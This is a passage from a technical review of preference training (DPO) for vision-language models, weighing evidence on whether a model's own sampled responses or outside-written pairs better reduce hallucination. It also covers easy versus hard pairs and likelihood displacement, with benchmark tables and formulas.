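| RLHF-V | Mixed | 85.6 | 3.16 | 78.5 | 41.1 | 67.8 |

The RLHF-V rows support using the model's own responses. Fresh pairs reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench about as much as the stored human corrections did, with far less damage to general ability. Adding the corrections back brought no clear benefit.

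With POVID's prompts, however, the stored pairs did better on both hallucination tests and increased the number of objects mentioned. Fresh pairs improved general helpfulness but barely changed the POPE score. Amirloo and colleagues attribute this to the purpose of the data. POVID's rejected answers contain deliberate hallucinations, whereas two samples from the same model may be equally accurate. Mixing stored and fresh pairs kept most of both benefits.

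POVID's preferred answers came from LLaVA's training data, and Yang and colleagues would count such answers as on-policy for a model that had learned from them. POVID therefore isn't a clear counterexample to the on-policy argument. GPT-4V wrote the rejected answers, though, and they were still useful. The argument about the penalty concerns only text that a model must learn to write, so it gives no reason to expect the same trouble with rejected answers, which the model must learn to avoid.

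### Sampling with a hallucination classifier

In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose another reason why outside text may fail. Suppose the model's most probable next word is a hallucination, and training raises the probability of a different word from an outside answer. They show that after one such update, the hallucinated word is still at least as probable as any other correct word. In the dog example, training on "recliner" wouldn't make "armchair" more probable than "tennis ball".

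This result doesn't cover the trained word itself. "Recliner" may eventually become more likely than "tennis ball", and the model would then describe the picture correctly. It explains why training on one unusual wording may not carry over to the wordings the model normally uses, but it doesn't prove that outside text can't correct an error.

Their method also guards against preferred responses that still contain a hallucination. They trained a classifier, based on Qwen2-VL 7B, on 8,400 responses labelled by the language model DeepSeek-V3. The classifier receives the image, the question, a correct answer and a response, and estimates the probability that the response contains a hallucination. The target model writes five responses per prompt. If all five probabilities fall on the same side of 50%, the method discards the prompt. Otherwise, the response with the lowest probability becomes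 the preferred one and the response with the highest becomes the rejected one.

Training has two rounds. The first uses reference answers as the preferred responses, mainly to make the model's responses longer. Only the second is on-policy. The table shows how different versions of the second round affected LLaVA-1.5 7B. All use the standard DPO loss except the last, the full method, which gives some pairs more weight.

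| Second round | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucinated object (%) | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after the first round) | 48.7 | 2.53 | 50 |
| Own responses | 13.7 | 2.86 | 34 |
| Reference answers as preferred responses | 24.3 | 2.40 | 48 |
| Own responses, no prompts discarded | 19.0 | 2.14 | 65 |
| Own responses, full method | 12.3 | 3.01 | 30 |

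The second and third rows repeat the replacement test of *RLAIF-V* with machine-judged pairs and reference answers. The model's own responses again worked much better, although the reference answers were at least as accurate. Both earlier explanations remain possible, because the reference answers also differ in style from the rejected responses.

The fourth row shows the limits of on-policy data. Keeping every prompt nearly doubled the number of pairs, all made of the model's own responses, but 65% of MMHal-Bench answers then contained a hallucination, compared with 61% for the original LLaVA-1.5. Familiar wording helps little if the preferred response is wrong, so the judge still has to be good. The judge here was a newer model than the target and had access to the correct answer.

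### Own responses without a judge

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, keep the model's own responses but use no judge to rank them. They noticed that LLaVA-1.5 often attends to the right part of an image and still gives a wrong answer. Their method uses the model's attention to find the most relevant region. The model answers once with a close-up of this region added to the image and once with the region erased, and the first answer is treated as the preferred one.

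A second kind of pair trains the model to cope with poor images. The rejected answer comes from a noisy copy of the image. To generate the preferred answer, the method combines the model's next-token scores for the clean and noisy images as $(1+\lambda)\,s_{\text{clean}} - \lambda\,s_{\text{noisy}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contrast. This favours words that depend on details visible only in the clean image. The method uses a CLIP score to weight each kind of pair in training, but not to choose between the answers.

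The target model produced every answer in these pairs, but it wrote the preferred ones with a close-up and a special prompt, or with altered token scores, and it may give them a much lower probability without this help. Zhang, Li and colleagues are therefore too generous in calling the pairs on-policy by definition. They limit the problem by discarding pairs whose likelihood gap falls outside a chosen range.

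They compared their method with ordinary DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections, using the same source of images and prompts. The two Qwen models date from 2025. The table gives the percentage of responses on AMBER that contain any hallucination.

| Model | Before training | Human corrections | Own answers (P²-DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 36.4 | 34.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 39.1 | 39.5 | 38.2 |
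| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 29.0 | 29.3 | 24.9 |

The human corrections did not improve the newer models' results on this test, which is unsurprising because they corrected errors made by much older models. The models' own answers clearly helped the 7B Qwen model but helped the 3B one only slightly. On MMHal-Bench, the 7B model's score rose from 3.47 to 3.63 with the human corrections and to 3.94 with its own answers.

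P²-DPO also differs from ordinary DPO by including a loss term that rewards the model for relying on the close-up. Tests on LLaVA-1.5 compared the full method with versions that lacked one part. The full method had an AMBER rate of 29.3%, slightly worse than in the main results. Without the extra term, the rate was 33.1%. With only one of the two kinds of pair, it was 33.6% or 34.7%, about the same as with the human corrections. All these versions trained on the model's own answers, so using those answers explains only a small part of the improvement.

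## Are pairs made by others easier for the model to tell apart?

The on-policy argument is about responses that a model would almost never write. Zhou and colleagues instead argued that when pairs come from people or other models, the target model can too easily tell the preferred response from the rejected one. Whether they are right depends partly on what it means for a model to prefer a response.

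### Three meanings of a model's preference

A model's preference can mean the response it gives a higher probability, or the one it picks when asked to compare the two. After DPO, it can also mean the response with the higher implicit reward, which is the one whose probability training raised by a larger factor.

The model's probabilities, its implicit reward and its answer when asked to choose can disagree about which of two sentences is better. In the dog example, the reference model gave the true sentence about an armchair a log-probability of −14 and the false one about a tennis ball −12. Suppose a short DPO run moves them to −13.6 and −12.4. The false sentence is still about three times as likely as the true one. But training has made the true sentence more likely and the false one less likely, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit reward is 0.08 higher for the true one. If someone shows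 the model both sentences and asks which fits the photograph, it might pick either, because comparing two sentences is a different task from writing one.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that in text models the response with the higher implicit reward is often not the more probable one. When the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability, DPO rarely reverses the order, even though its loss falls as the implicit reward margin widens. They consider the probabilities more important in practice, because those determine what the model writes.

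The judgment a model gives when asked can also differ from its implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, put Mistral 7B, a text model, through three rounds of self-rewarding. In every round, its judgments and its implicit reward disagreed on 48 to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The implicit reward mostly reproduces the old labels on pairs from the previous round, so much of that disagreement comes from the model now judging the same responses differently.

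The implicit reward can't show which pairs are easy at the start of training, because it is zero for every response until the model changes. Zhou and colleagues used probability for their test. By this measure, a pair is easy if the model gives the preferred response a much higher likelihood than the rejected one, and hard if the two likelihoods are close. If the rejected response is more likely, the model has the order wrong.

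### The test on 500 samples

Zhou and colleagues took 500 samples from LLaVA-1.5 7B, a 2023 model, and used the CSR procedure to choose a preferred and a rejected response for each. They had GPT-4 turn each preferred response into a second rejected one. They told it to keep the format and order, to add, replace or change objects so that they were related to the image but wrong, and to make the changes hard to notice.

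Zhou and colleagues compared the probabilities that LLaVA-1.5 gave to all these responses. The preferred responses were easier to tell apart from GPT-4's versions than from the model's own rejected responses. The researchers conclude that this "partially supports" their claim. They plot the distributions but don't report the average gap or the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more probable.

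This result was almost guaranteed, because LLaVA-1.5 built its own responses from words to which it assigned high probability, whereas GPT-4 chose replacements without access to those probabilities. Replacing a word that had a probability of 1 in 2 with one that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 widens the likelihood gap by 6.2. An error that a person would easily miss can therefore produce a large gap.

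The test supports a narrower claim, which Yang and colleagues also make, that planted errors differ from those the target model tends to make. But it changed both the model that wrote the rejected response and the method of ranking. In the CSR pairs, LLaVA-1.5 wrote the rejected response, and CSR's score determined its rank. In the other pairs, GPT-4 was instructed to write the rejected response, so the ranking was fixed in advance.

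Zhou and colleagues didn't include a third set in which GPT-4 or a person ranked LLaVA-1.5's own responses. Such a set would have shown whether an outside judge makes pairs easier to tell apart. They also didn't test human-made pairs, although their claim covers these too, or train a model on each set to see which it learned more from.

### Changing the judge or the writer alone

Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, come closer to separating the two. In their method, ViPSy, the target model captions an image several times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each caption. A judge model compares these pictures with the original and lists the objects that recur. The target model then writes eight descriptions guided by this list, and the judge picks the ones the image supports best and worst.

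The choice of judge made almost no difference. Qwen3-VL 30B and GPT-5 mini agreed with 98.4% and 95.8% of the choices made by Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the usual judge. If different judges choose the same pairs, the likelihood gaps are the same, so an outside judge doesn't by itself make pairs easier to tell apart. However, all three are capable models from 2025, and a weaker judge or a person might choose differently.

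Which model wrote the descriptions mattered much more. Nam and Jeong averaged five error rates from Object HalBench and AMBER for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The average fell from 25.2 to 3.7 when the model wrote its own descriptions, but only to between 11.2 and 16.0 when one of the three larger models wrote them. In each case, the same model wrote both responses in a pair, so a difference in style between them can't explain the weaker results. But Nam and Jeong didn't measure the likelihood gaps, and the larger models' pairs may instead have been worse because stronger models probably make fewer mistakes, which would leave the judge with fewer real errors to reject.

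In another experiment, pairs were harder for the model to tell apart after another model had reworded them. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, had LLaVA-1.5 7B write several versions of the next sentence in a description. They used two object detectors to check which objects were in the image, and paired a sentence without hallucinations with one that contained them. GPT-4 then rewrote both sentences in each of the 8,600 pairs.

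The model trained on its own wording reached a lower DPO loss and separated the two responses more clearly than the model trained on GPT-4's wording. Training on the pairs rewritten by GPT-4 also gave slightly worse results, with hallucinated objects in 4.8% of responses on Object HalBench instead of 4.3%, and an MM-Vet score of 31.3 instead of 32.6. This experiment measured separation during training, while the test on 500 samples measured the likelihood gap beforehand, so the two results don't contradict each other. But this one is evidence against a general rule that outside wording makes pairs easy to tell apart.

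### Which response comes from outside

Text that the target model didn't write tends to be improbable under that model. Using such text as the rejected response therefore makes the likelihood gap more positive, as in the test with GPT-4's edits, while using it as the preferred response makes the gap more negative and the model more likely to rank the pair in the wrong order.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Expected likelihood gap | Example |
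|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Same response with GPT-4's errors | Positive | The test on 500 samples |
| Human correction | Target model | Negative | RLHF-V, used to train Muffin |
| Target model | Target model | Small, of either sign | RLAIF-V |
| Other models | Other models | Of either sign | VLFeedback |

*LeanPO* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the second row. They measured the average log-probability per token that LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which answers questions about videos, gave to responses from several sources. These included reference answers, the model's own answers, answers it gave after misleading text, and both responses from an existing preference dataset. The reference answers were the most trustworthy but had the lowest probability. A pair that prefers a reference answer to the model's own answer will therefore often have a negative gap.

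Even when the gap is large and negative, the model can still recognise the outside text by its style, as the reward models trained on POVID and RLHF-V probably did. This shortcut is a different problem from the one Zhou and colleagues describe, in which the model learns little from the pair because it already prefers the right response.

Pairs a model makes itself can also be easy for it to tell apart. Wang, Huang and colleagues had the video model write its preferred response with the correct answer as a hint, then revise it. The model wrote the rejected response without the hint, from an altered copy of the video. In nearly all these pairs, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability. Wang, Huang and colleagues wanted this difference because they believe a model's ordinary samples differ too little in likelihood for efficient training. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast,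 see small differences as an advantage.

Careful editing can make a pair look harder to tell apart. In *VaPR* (2025), rejected responses made by targeted editing stayed closer in style and length to the preferred ones than in other datasets, even when they exceeded 100 tokens. But the model may still assign very different probabilities to two similarly worded responses, since one improbable word can make a response much less likely.

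### Likelihood gaps in existing datasets

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) made the most direct later measurement in *DA-DPO*. They used LLaVA-1.5 7B to calculate the likelihood gap for pairs from two datasets, VLFeedback and BPO. BPO has 180,000 pairs, whose rejected responses come from weakening the image or having a language model insert errors. They also compared the CLIP scores of the two responses in each pair. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher.

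| Dataset | Measure | Questions | Descriptions | Text in images | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPO | LLaVA-1.5 probability | 84.8 | 50.5 | 62.8 | 64.2 |
| BPO | CLIP score | 58.8 | 89.5 | 98.3 | 77.3 |
| VLFeedback | LLaVA-1.5 probability | 81.0 | 51.9 | – | 77.2 |
| VLFeedback | CLIP score | 58.3 | 63.5 | – | 59.0 |

The figures for questions fit the complaint about outside data fairly well, because LLaVA-1.5 already gave the preferred answer the higher probability more than four times out of five. For descriptions, it did so barely more often than chance. The complaint therefore has the least support for descriptions, which matter most to CSR because many of its training prompts ask for them.

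CLIP put nearly 90% of the description pairs in BPO in the right order, so the descriptions differed in detectable ways. A pair can therefore be easy for one model to tell apart and hard for another.

These percentages measure how often the model ranked the two responses correctly, but not how far apart their log-probabilities were. They also depend on length, because each extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. Chen and colleagues found that, on one set of text pairs, Zephyr 7B gave the preferred response the higher total only 42% of the time, but the higher average per token 54% of the time. If the preferred descriptions in BPO and VLFeedback are longer than the rejected ones, LLaVA-1.5 may be better at telling those pairs apart than the table suggests.

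Qiu and colleagues give no comparable figures for self-made or human-judged pairs, so their results can't show whether outside pairs are easier than a model's own. For text, Chen and colleagues tested reference models on several common preference datasets, including human judgments collected by Anthropic and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The models reliably put the pairs in the right order on few of these datasets, so human-judged pairs are not generally easy for text models.

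### The narrowing reward gap in CSR

Zhou and colleagues also argue that CSR's pairs become harder to distinguish as training continues. On 500 examples, the CLIP scores of the preferred and rejected responses rose and moved closer together over three rounds. They say this strengthens learning.

The average rewards for the 7B model show a similar change. The last column of the table gives the average benchmark score of the model that wrote each round's pairs. (The first score, 66.61, is that of the untrained model.)

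| Round | Preferred reward | Rejected reward | Gap | Score of the model that wrote the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4885 | 0.4551 | 0.0334 | 66.61 |
| 2 | 0.5040 | 0.4788 | 0.0252 | 71.02 |
| 3 | 0.5052 | 0.4789 | 0.0263 | 71.74 |
| 4 | 0.5055 | 0.4794 | 0.0261 | 72.09 |
| 5 | 0.5066 | 0.4799 | 0.0267 | 72.24 |

The gap in judge scores narrowed by about a quarter after the first round and then stayed roughly the same. This gap depends mostly on CLIP, so the target model's likelihood gap could have stayed the same or even widened.

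The responses may have become more alike. After a round of training on the same prompts, the model probably writes fewer bad responses to them. Between the first two rounds, the reward for rejected responses rose by 0.024, while the reward for preferred responses rose by 0.016. If the two responses in a pair are now almost equally accurate, they are hard to tell apart because there is little difference to learn from, and the label may be close to arbitrary. The pairs are more useful for training if the rejected responses still contain errors that the model fails to recognise. Checking how often the preferred response is still more accurate in later rounds could settle this, but Zhou and colleagues report no such count.

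The first round's pairs had the widest gap and brought most of the gain in benchmark scores, so the scores don't suggest that narrower gaps strengthened learning. They don't show that wide gaps are better either, because the first round started with the untrained model, which had the most room to improve.

### Hard pairs and wrong labels

Pairs ranked by the model's own probabilities are the easiest for it to tell apart, by the measure that Zhou and colleagues used for outside data, because their order never contradicts the model's. A pair therefore isn't useful just because it reflects the model's current preferences. It reveals an error only if the judge disagrees with the model and is right.

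Some disagreements are the judge's mistakes, and these make up a larger share of the hard pairs as the model improves. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model's probabilities put half the pairs in the right order, the judge is right and the model wrong on 45% of all pairs, while the model is right and the judge wrong on 5%, so one in ten disagreements comes from a wrong label. If the model gets 80% right and the judge's accuracy stays the same, the figures are 18% and 8%, and almost a third of the disagreements come from wrong labels.

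BPO seems to contain some mislabelled pairs. Qiu and colleagues divided its pairs into four equal groups by likelihood gap (chosen minus rejected). LLaVA-1.5 gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 36% of all pairs, so the lowest quarter must consist entirely of such pairs. Training on this quarter did not reduce hallucination the most. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to confusing or mislabelled pairs, including some in which the rejected answer was correct.

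The likelihood gap also doesn't show how probable the two responses are. An editor could write two elaborate sentences about the dog, one with an armchair and one with a tennis ball, and the model might give each a log-probability of −40. The gap would be zero, but the model would almost never write either sentence, so making the false one less likely would change little. A rejected response is most useful when the model is likely to write it and it is worse than the preferred one. Responses sampled from the target model are usually likely enough, whoever ranks them, but only an accurate judge can ensure that the rejected one is worse.

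## Do easily distinguished pairs teach the model less?

Zhou and colleagues' complaint about outside data holds only if the target model can easily tell such pairs apart and also learns less from easy pairs. Part of the answer to whether it learns less follows from the DPO loss, without any experiment.

### The weight of a pair in DPO

Let $M = \beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]$ be a pair's implicit reward margin. The pair's loss is $-\log \sigma(M)$, and the slope of this function is $-\sigma(-M)$. The chain rule then gives the gradient, which determines how a training step changes the model's parameters:

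$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)\big]$$

The reference model is frozen, so it contributes no term to the bracket. The bracket gives the direction that makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-M)$ weights the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight could make a text model degenerate.

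| Implicit reward margin | −3 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

At the first step, every margin is 0, so every pair has a weight of 0.5, whatever the likelihood gap between its responses. The pair about the sleeping dog, where the model gives the rejected response the higher likelihood, starts with the same weight as a pair whose preferred response is already a million times as likely as the rejected one. A pair loses weight only as training widens its margin.

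An easy pair can still teach the model little, because the loss depends on ratios of probabilities, not on how often the model makes the mistake. Suppose the rejected response contains a planted error, a word to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000. If training makes that word a thousand times less likely and changes nothing else, the margin grows by 0.69, but the model writes the error only 0.1 percentage points less often. For a word with a probability of 1 in 2, the same thousandfold reduction would also add 0.69 to the margin, but it would remove a mistake the model was making half the time.

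Easy pairs also seem to lose their weight in training sooner. Qiu and colleagues set aside a tenth of the BPO dataset, sorted those pairs by difficulty and tracked their implicit rewards while LLaVA-1.5 7B, a 2023 model, trained on the rest. The easiest quarter had higher rewards than the hardest quarter throughout training. Qiu and colleagues call this overfitting to easy pairs, but overfitting usually means that a model does well on its training data and badly on new data, and the model had not trained on these pairs. Ordinary DPO also lowered the model's scores on several tests of general ability, which is better evidence of harm.

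### Changing the weights by difficulty

DA-DPO, the method that Qiu and colleagues proposed in January 2026, gives each pair its own value of $\beta$. It uses two measures of difficulty, the likelihood gap under LLaVA-1.5 7B and the gap between the two responses' CLIP scores. A pair with a large gap counts as easy. For each measure, the method converts the gap $g$ to a number between 0 and 1 that reflects where the pair stands in the dataset, then combines the two:

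$$b = 1 + w\,\Phi\Big(\frac{g_{\text{CLIP}} - \mu_{\text{CLIP}}}{s_{\text{CLIP}}}\Big) + (1-w)\,\Phi\Big(\frac{g_{\text{like}} - \mu_{\text{like}}}{s_{\text{like}}}\Big)$$

$\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each gap over the dataset, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share $w$ is larger if CLIP ranks more pairs in the labelled order than LLaVA-1.5 does. Training replaces $\beta$ with $b\beta$, so the hardest pairs keep a value near $\beta$ and the easiest get nearly $2\beta$.

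Qiu and colleagues describe this as giving easy pairs less weight, which is true only later in training. The weight becomes $b\,\sigma(-bM)$, where $M$ is the margin calculated with the original $\beta$. At the first step, the weight is 0.5 for the hardest pairs and 1 for the easiest, so the easiest pairs start with twice the influence. At equal margins, their weight drops below that of the hardest pairs once $M$ passes about 0.88. At a margin of 3, the easiest pairs have a weight of 0.005 and the hardest have 0.05.

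The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B trained on BPO. SEED-Bench is a large multiple-choice test of general image understanding.

| Training | $\beta$ | AMBER, responses with any hallucination (%) | SEED-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.4 | 66.1 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 35.7 | 57.8 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 30.0 | 47.9 |
| DPO | 0.3 | 29.4 | 54.7 |
| DA-DPO | 0.1, before the change | 32.5 | 64.2 |
| DA-DPO | 0.2, before the change | 28.0 | 64.8 |

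In the paper's main comparison, the hallucination rate was 35.7% with DPO and 28.0% with DA-DPO, but the two runs used different values of $\beta$. DA-DPO multiplies a starting $\beta$ of 0.2 by $b$, which averages about 1.5, so its average $\beta$ is about 0.3. Ordinary DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.3 reached 29.4%. Most of the reduction in hallucination therefore probably came from a larger $\beta$, which developers can choose without measuring difficulty.

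The benefit for general ability is harder to dismiss. No run of ordinary DPO scored above 58% on SEED-Bench, whereas DA-DPO scored about 64 or 65% with the two lower values of $\beta$. The advantage shrank at higher values, with DA-DPO scoring 58.4% at a starting value of 0.3, and no version matched the untrained model.

DA-DPO also helped on pairs that people had judged, which matters because the complaint about easy pairs concerns outside data in general. With the pairs of Sun and colleagues, the AMBER rate was 33.7% after DPO and 27.6% after DA-DPO. With VLFeedback, which GPT-4V judged, it was 34.5% and 29.7%. The larger $\beta$ may again explain part of these gains. In a small test on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a 2025 model, DA-DPO cut the AMBER rate from 48.8% before training to 42.3%. But the model also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images (57.6%, down from 68.0%), and its POPE score fell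 from 88.6 to 80.6.

### Training on one level of difficulty

A more direct test is to train separate models on easy and hard pairs. Qiu and colleagues sorted the pairs in BPO by each measure, divided them into four equal groups and trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on each with ordinary DPO. The table shows the percentage of responses with any hallucination on AMBER and the percentage with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench. Before training, these rates were 36.4% and 54.7%.

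| Group | Likelihood gap: AMBER | Likelihood gap: Object HalBench | CLIP gap: AMBER | CLIP gap: Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap (hardest) | 35.4 | 46.7 | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Second | 32.3 | 42.3 | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| Third | 30.5 | 48.3 | 37.9 | 51.0 |
| Largest gap (easiest) | 32.4 | 46.3 | 38.9 | 52.7 |

If easy pairs taught the model less, the rates would rise from the top of each column to the bottom. They clearly do only in the last column. When pairs are ranked by likelihood gap, the measure Zhou and colleagues used, the hardest quarter gave the worst AMBER result and the third quarter the best. On Object HalBench, the second quarter gave the best result and the others differed little. That test has only 300 responses, so a two-point difference is six responses.

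The model trained on the hardest quarter may have done poorly on AMBER partly because its descriptions were longer or fuller. It mentioned 59.1% of the objects in the images, compared with 54 to 56% for the other three. This doesn't explain the CLIP results, because the model trained on the easiest pairs according to CLIP mentioned the fewest objects in its column and still hallucinated slightly more than the rest.

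The groups probably also differ in type of prompt. LLaVA-1.5 ranks BPO's question pairs well and its description pairs poorly, while CLIP does the reverse, so the easiest quarter by LLaVA-1.5's ranking probably contains many questions and the easiest quarter by CLIP's many descriptions. A fair test would sort the pairs within each type of prompt.

Discarding the easy pairs gave no consistent gain. Without the easiest quarter, Object HalBench improved from 43.3% to 38.3%, but the AMBER rate rose from 35.7% to 37.8% and the SEED-Bench score fell from 57.7% to 51.1%. Without the easiest half, Object HalBench was 42.7%, almost the same as with the full dataset, but the SEED-Bench score was still lower than with the full dataset, at 52.2%. Easy pairs may help preserve general ability even when they do little for accuracy.

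Pairs of images give clearer support for the complaint that easily distinguished pairs teach the model less. *MDPO*, by Wang and colleagues, adds a second comparison to DPO, which trains the model to assign the same response a higher probability with the right image than with a worse one. After training with unrelated pictures as the worse images, Bunny, a 3B model from 2024, hallucinated an object in 40.7% of its responses on Object HalBench. With crops of the right image, the rate was 27.0% or 33.7%, depending on the size of the crop. With lightly altered copies, which may not have been worse at all, it was 32.3%.

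An unrelated picture is too easy to reject because the model can do so without checking any details. The text was the same in every comparison, so neither wording nor length can explain the difference. But the experiment tested images, and its result may not apply to rejected sentences, which can be easy to identify for other reasons.

### Wide gaps in text models

Experiments on text have mostly found that easily distinguished pairs train the model better. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used UltraFeedback, a set of text responses rated by a language model. They divided pairs of responses into three groups by the gap between their ratings, drew 5,000 pairs from each group and used them to train Llama 3 8B (2024) with DPO. The group with the widest gaps gave the best results on AlpacaEval 2, and the group with the narrowest gaps gave the worst.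 AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

A model learns little from a pair that is hard because the responses are equally good. A further test used 2,000 training pairs in which both responses had the same score, so the preferred one was chosen arbitrarily. Llama's win rate fell from 10.2% before training to 6.3% when both responses were good and 7.6% when both were bad. Mistral 7B improved slightly from a very low base.

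Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion with another measure. They trained a model on half the pairs, calculated the DPO loss on the other half, and repeated this with different splits. By this measure, a pair is hard if what the model learned from other pairs doesn't carry over to it. Across 40 runs with different data, models of 2B to 9B parameters learned the same 300 test pairs in much the same order.

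Four models with 7B to 9B parameters did better when trained on only about the easiest half of the pairs. Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% to 24.9%. Keeping only the very easiest pairs worked less well.

Some of this gain may come from the judge's preference for long answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge. When Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer judge, training on the easier pairs raised Llama's plain win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but its length-adjusted rate was 8.9%, slightly below the 9.4% for ordinary DPO.

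### When both responses become less likely

Hard pairs may do harm through likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the DPO loss but also makes the preferred response less likely, usually along with the rejected one. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, traced this to pairs whose responses the network represents too similarly.

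A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the inner product of its internal state with a vector for that word. Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, one for how affirmative the word is and one for how emphatic it is. "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−2, 1).

Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its state in the direction of the difference between their vectors, (1, −1). One such step lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, widening the gap between them, which reduces the loss. But the step also raises the score of "Yes" by 1, so repeated steps move probability from both negative words to "Yes".

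Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained OLMo 1B on one prompt at a time to prefer "No" to "Never". On average over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

For longer responses, they measure similarity with a score they call CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

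$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. In tests on groups of 512 pairs, training on higher-scoring groups always reduced the probability of the preferred responses more. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the size of this drop. A pair whose responses differ by only a few edits therefore does not necessarily cause a large drop, though the experiment did not include images.

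Displacement can make a model much less safe. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model marked refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The only purpose of DPO on these pairs was to make the model refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

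Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. So did using responses written by other models and labelled by people. This is some evidence against the view that closer pairs strengthen learning, because the pairs that caused the drop were the target model's own responses. But a refusal is a special case, since almost any other response to an unsafe prompt is worse. In the dog example, probability that leaves "armchair" might go to "recliner", which would do no harm. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general training for that reason.

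Preferred responses also become less likely when vision-language models are trained, but this may not be the models' main problem. Wang and colleagues added a term to the loss, $-\log \sigma(\beta\rho(y_w) - \delta)$ with $\delta = 0$, that penalises the model when the preferred response becomes less likely. This anchor alone lowered Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench only from 44.3% to 40.3%. The comparison between images alone lowered it to 34.3%, and the two together lowered it to 27.0%.

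Pang and colleagues propose changing the loss for hard pairs instead of discarding them. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs with wider judge-score gaps, from widest to narrowest. It then trains the model to imitate only the preferred response in the hardest tenth or so of UltraFeedback pairs. Imitation raises the preferred response's probability directly, so it avoids displacement on those pairs.

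MixDPO raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% with DPO to 14.4%, but lowered its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method also depends on choosing a good threshold. As the threshold assigned more pairs to imitation, the AlpacaEval 2 score dropped to 6.5% and then 3.8%, below ordinary DPO.

The same experiments cast some doubt on displacement as the explanation. Pang and colleagues tried several other remedies for displacement, including filtering by CHES score and adding an imitation term for every pair, but none matched ordinary DPO on the length-adjusted score. If displacement were the main obstacle in general training, at least some of these remedies should have helped.

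### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of an easy pair. A large judge-score gap means that one response is clearly better, while a large likelihood gap means that the target model already assigns the better response a much higher likelihood. The dog pair is easy by the first measure, since any competent judge can see that there is no tennis ball, but hard by the second, since the model assigns the false sentence a higher likelihood. Both properties make the pair useful. The advantage of wide judge-score gaps in text is therefore compatible with the idea that a model learns most from its own mistakes.

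Different definitions can't explain every conflict. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) sorted text pairs by the implicit reward margin of a model that had already been through preference training. Training on the tenth of the pairs with the lowest margins worked better than five other ways of choosing pairs, and better than training on the full dataset in more than two-thirds of their comparisons. Their four datasets included both human and machine judgments.

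Gao and colleagues measured almost the same thing, because the DPO loss on a pair depends only on its margin and is highest where the margin is lowest. But they found that the pairs with the lowest margins did harm, even though both groups used UltraFeedback.

The results may differ partly because the two groups used different models to measure difficulty. Gao and colleagues used copies of the target model trained on other pairs from the same dataset, so their measure reflects what that model can learn. Qi and colleagues usually used a different model from the one they trained, and a pair that is hard for one model may be learnable by the other. The groups also divided the data differently, with Gao and colleagues discarding the hardest 40 or 50% of pairs and Qi and colleagues keeping only the hardest 10%.

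Qi and colleagues' theory doesn't settle the question. They argue that pairs with margins near zero have the largest gradients, but the gradient's weight depends on the target model's own margin, which starts at zero for every pair. Their method also ranks pairs by the margin's signed value instead of its size, so it first picks the pairs that the measuring model gets most wrong rather than those with margins near zero.

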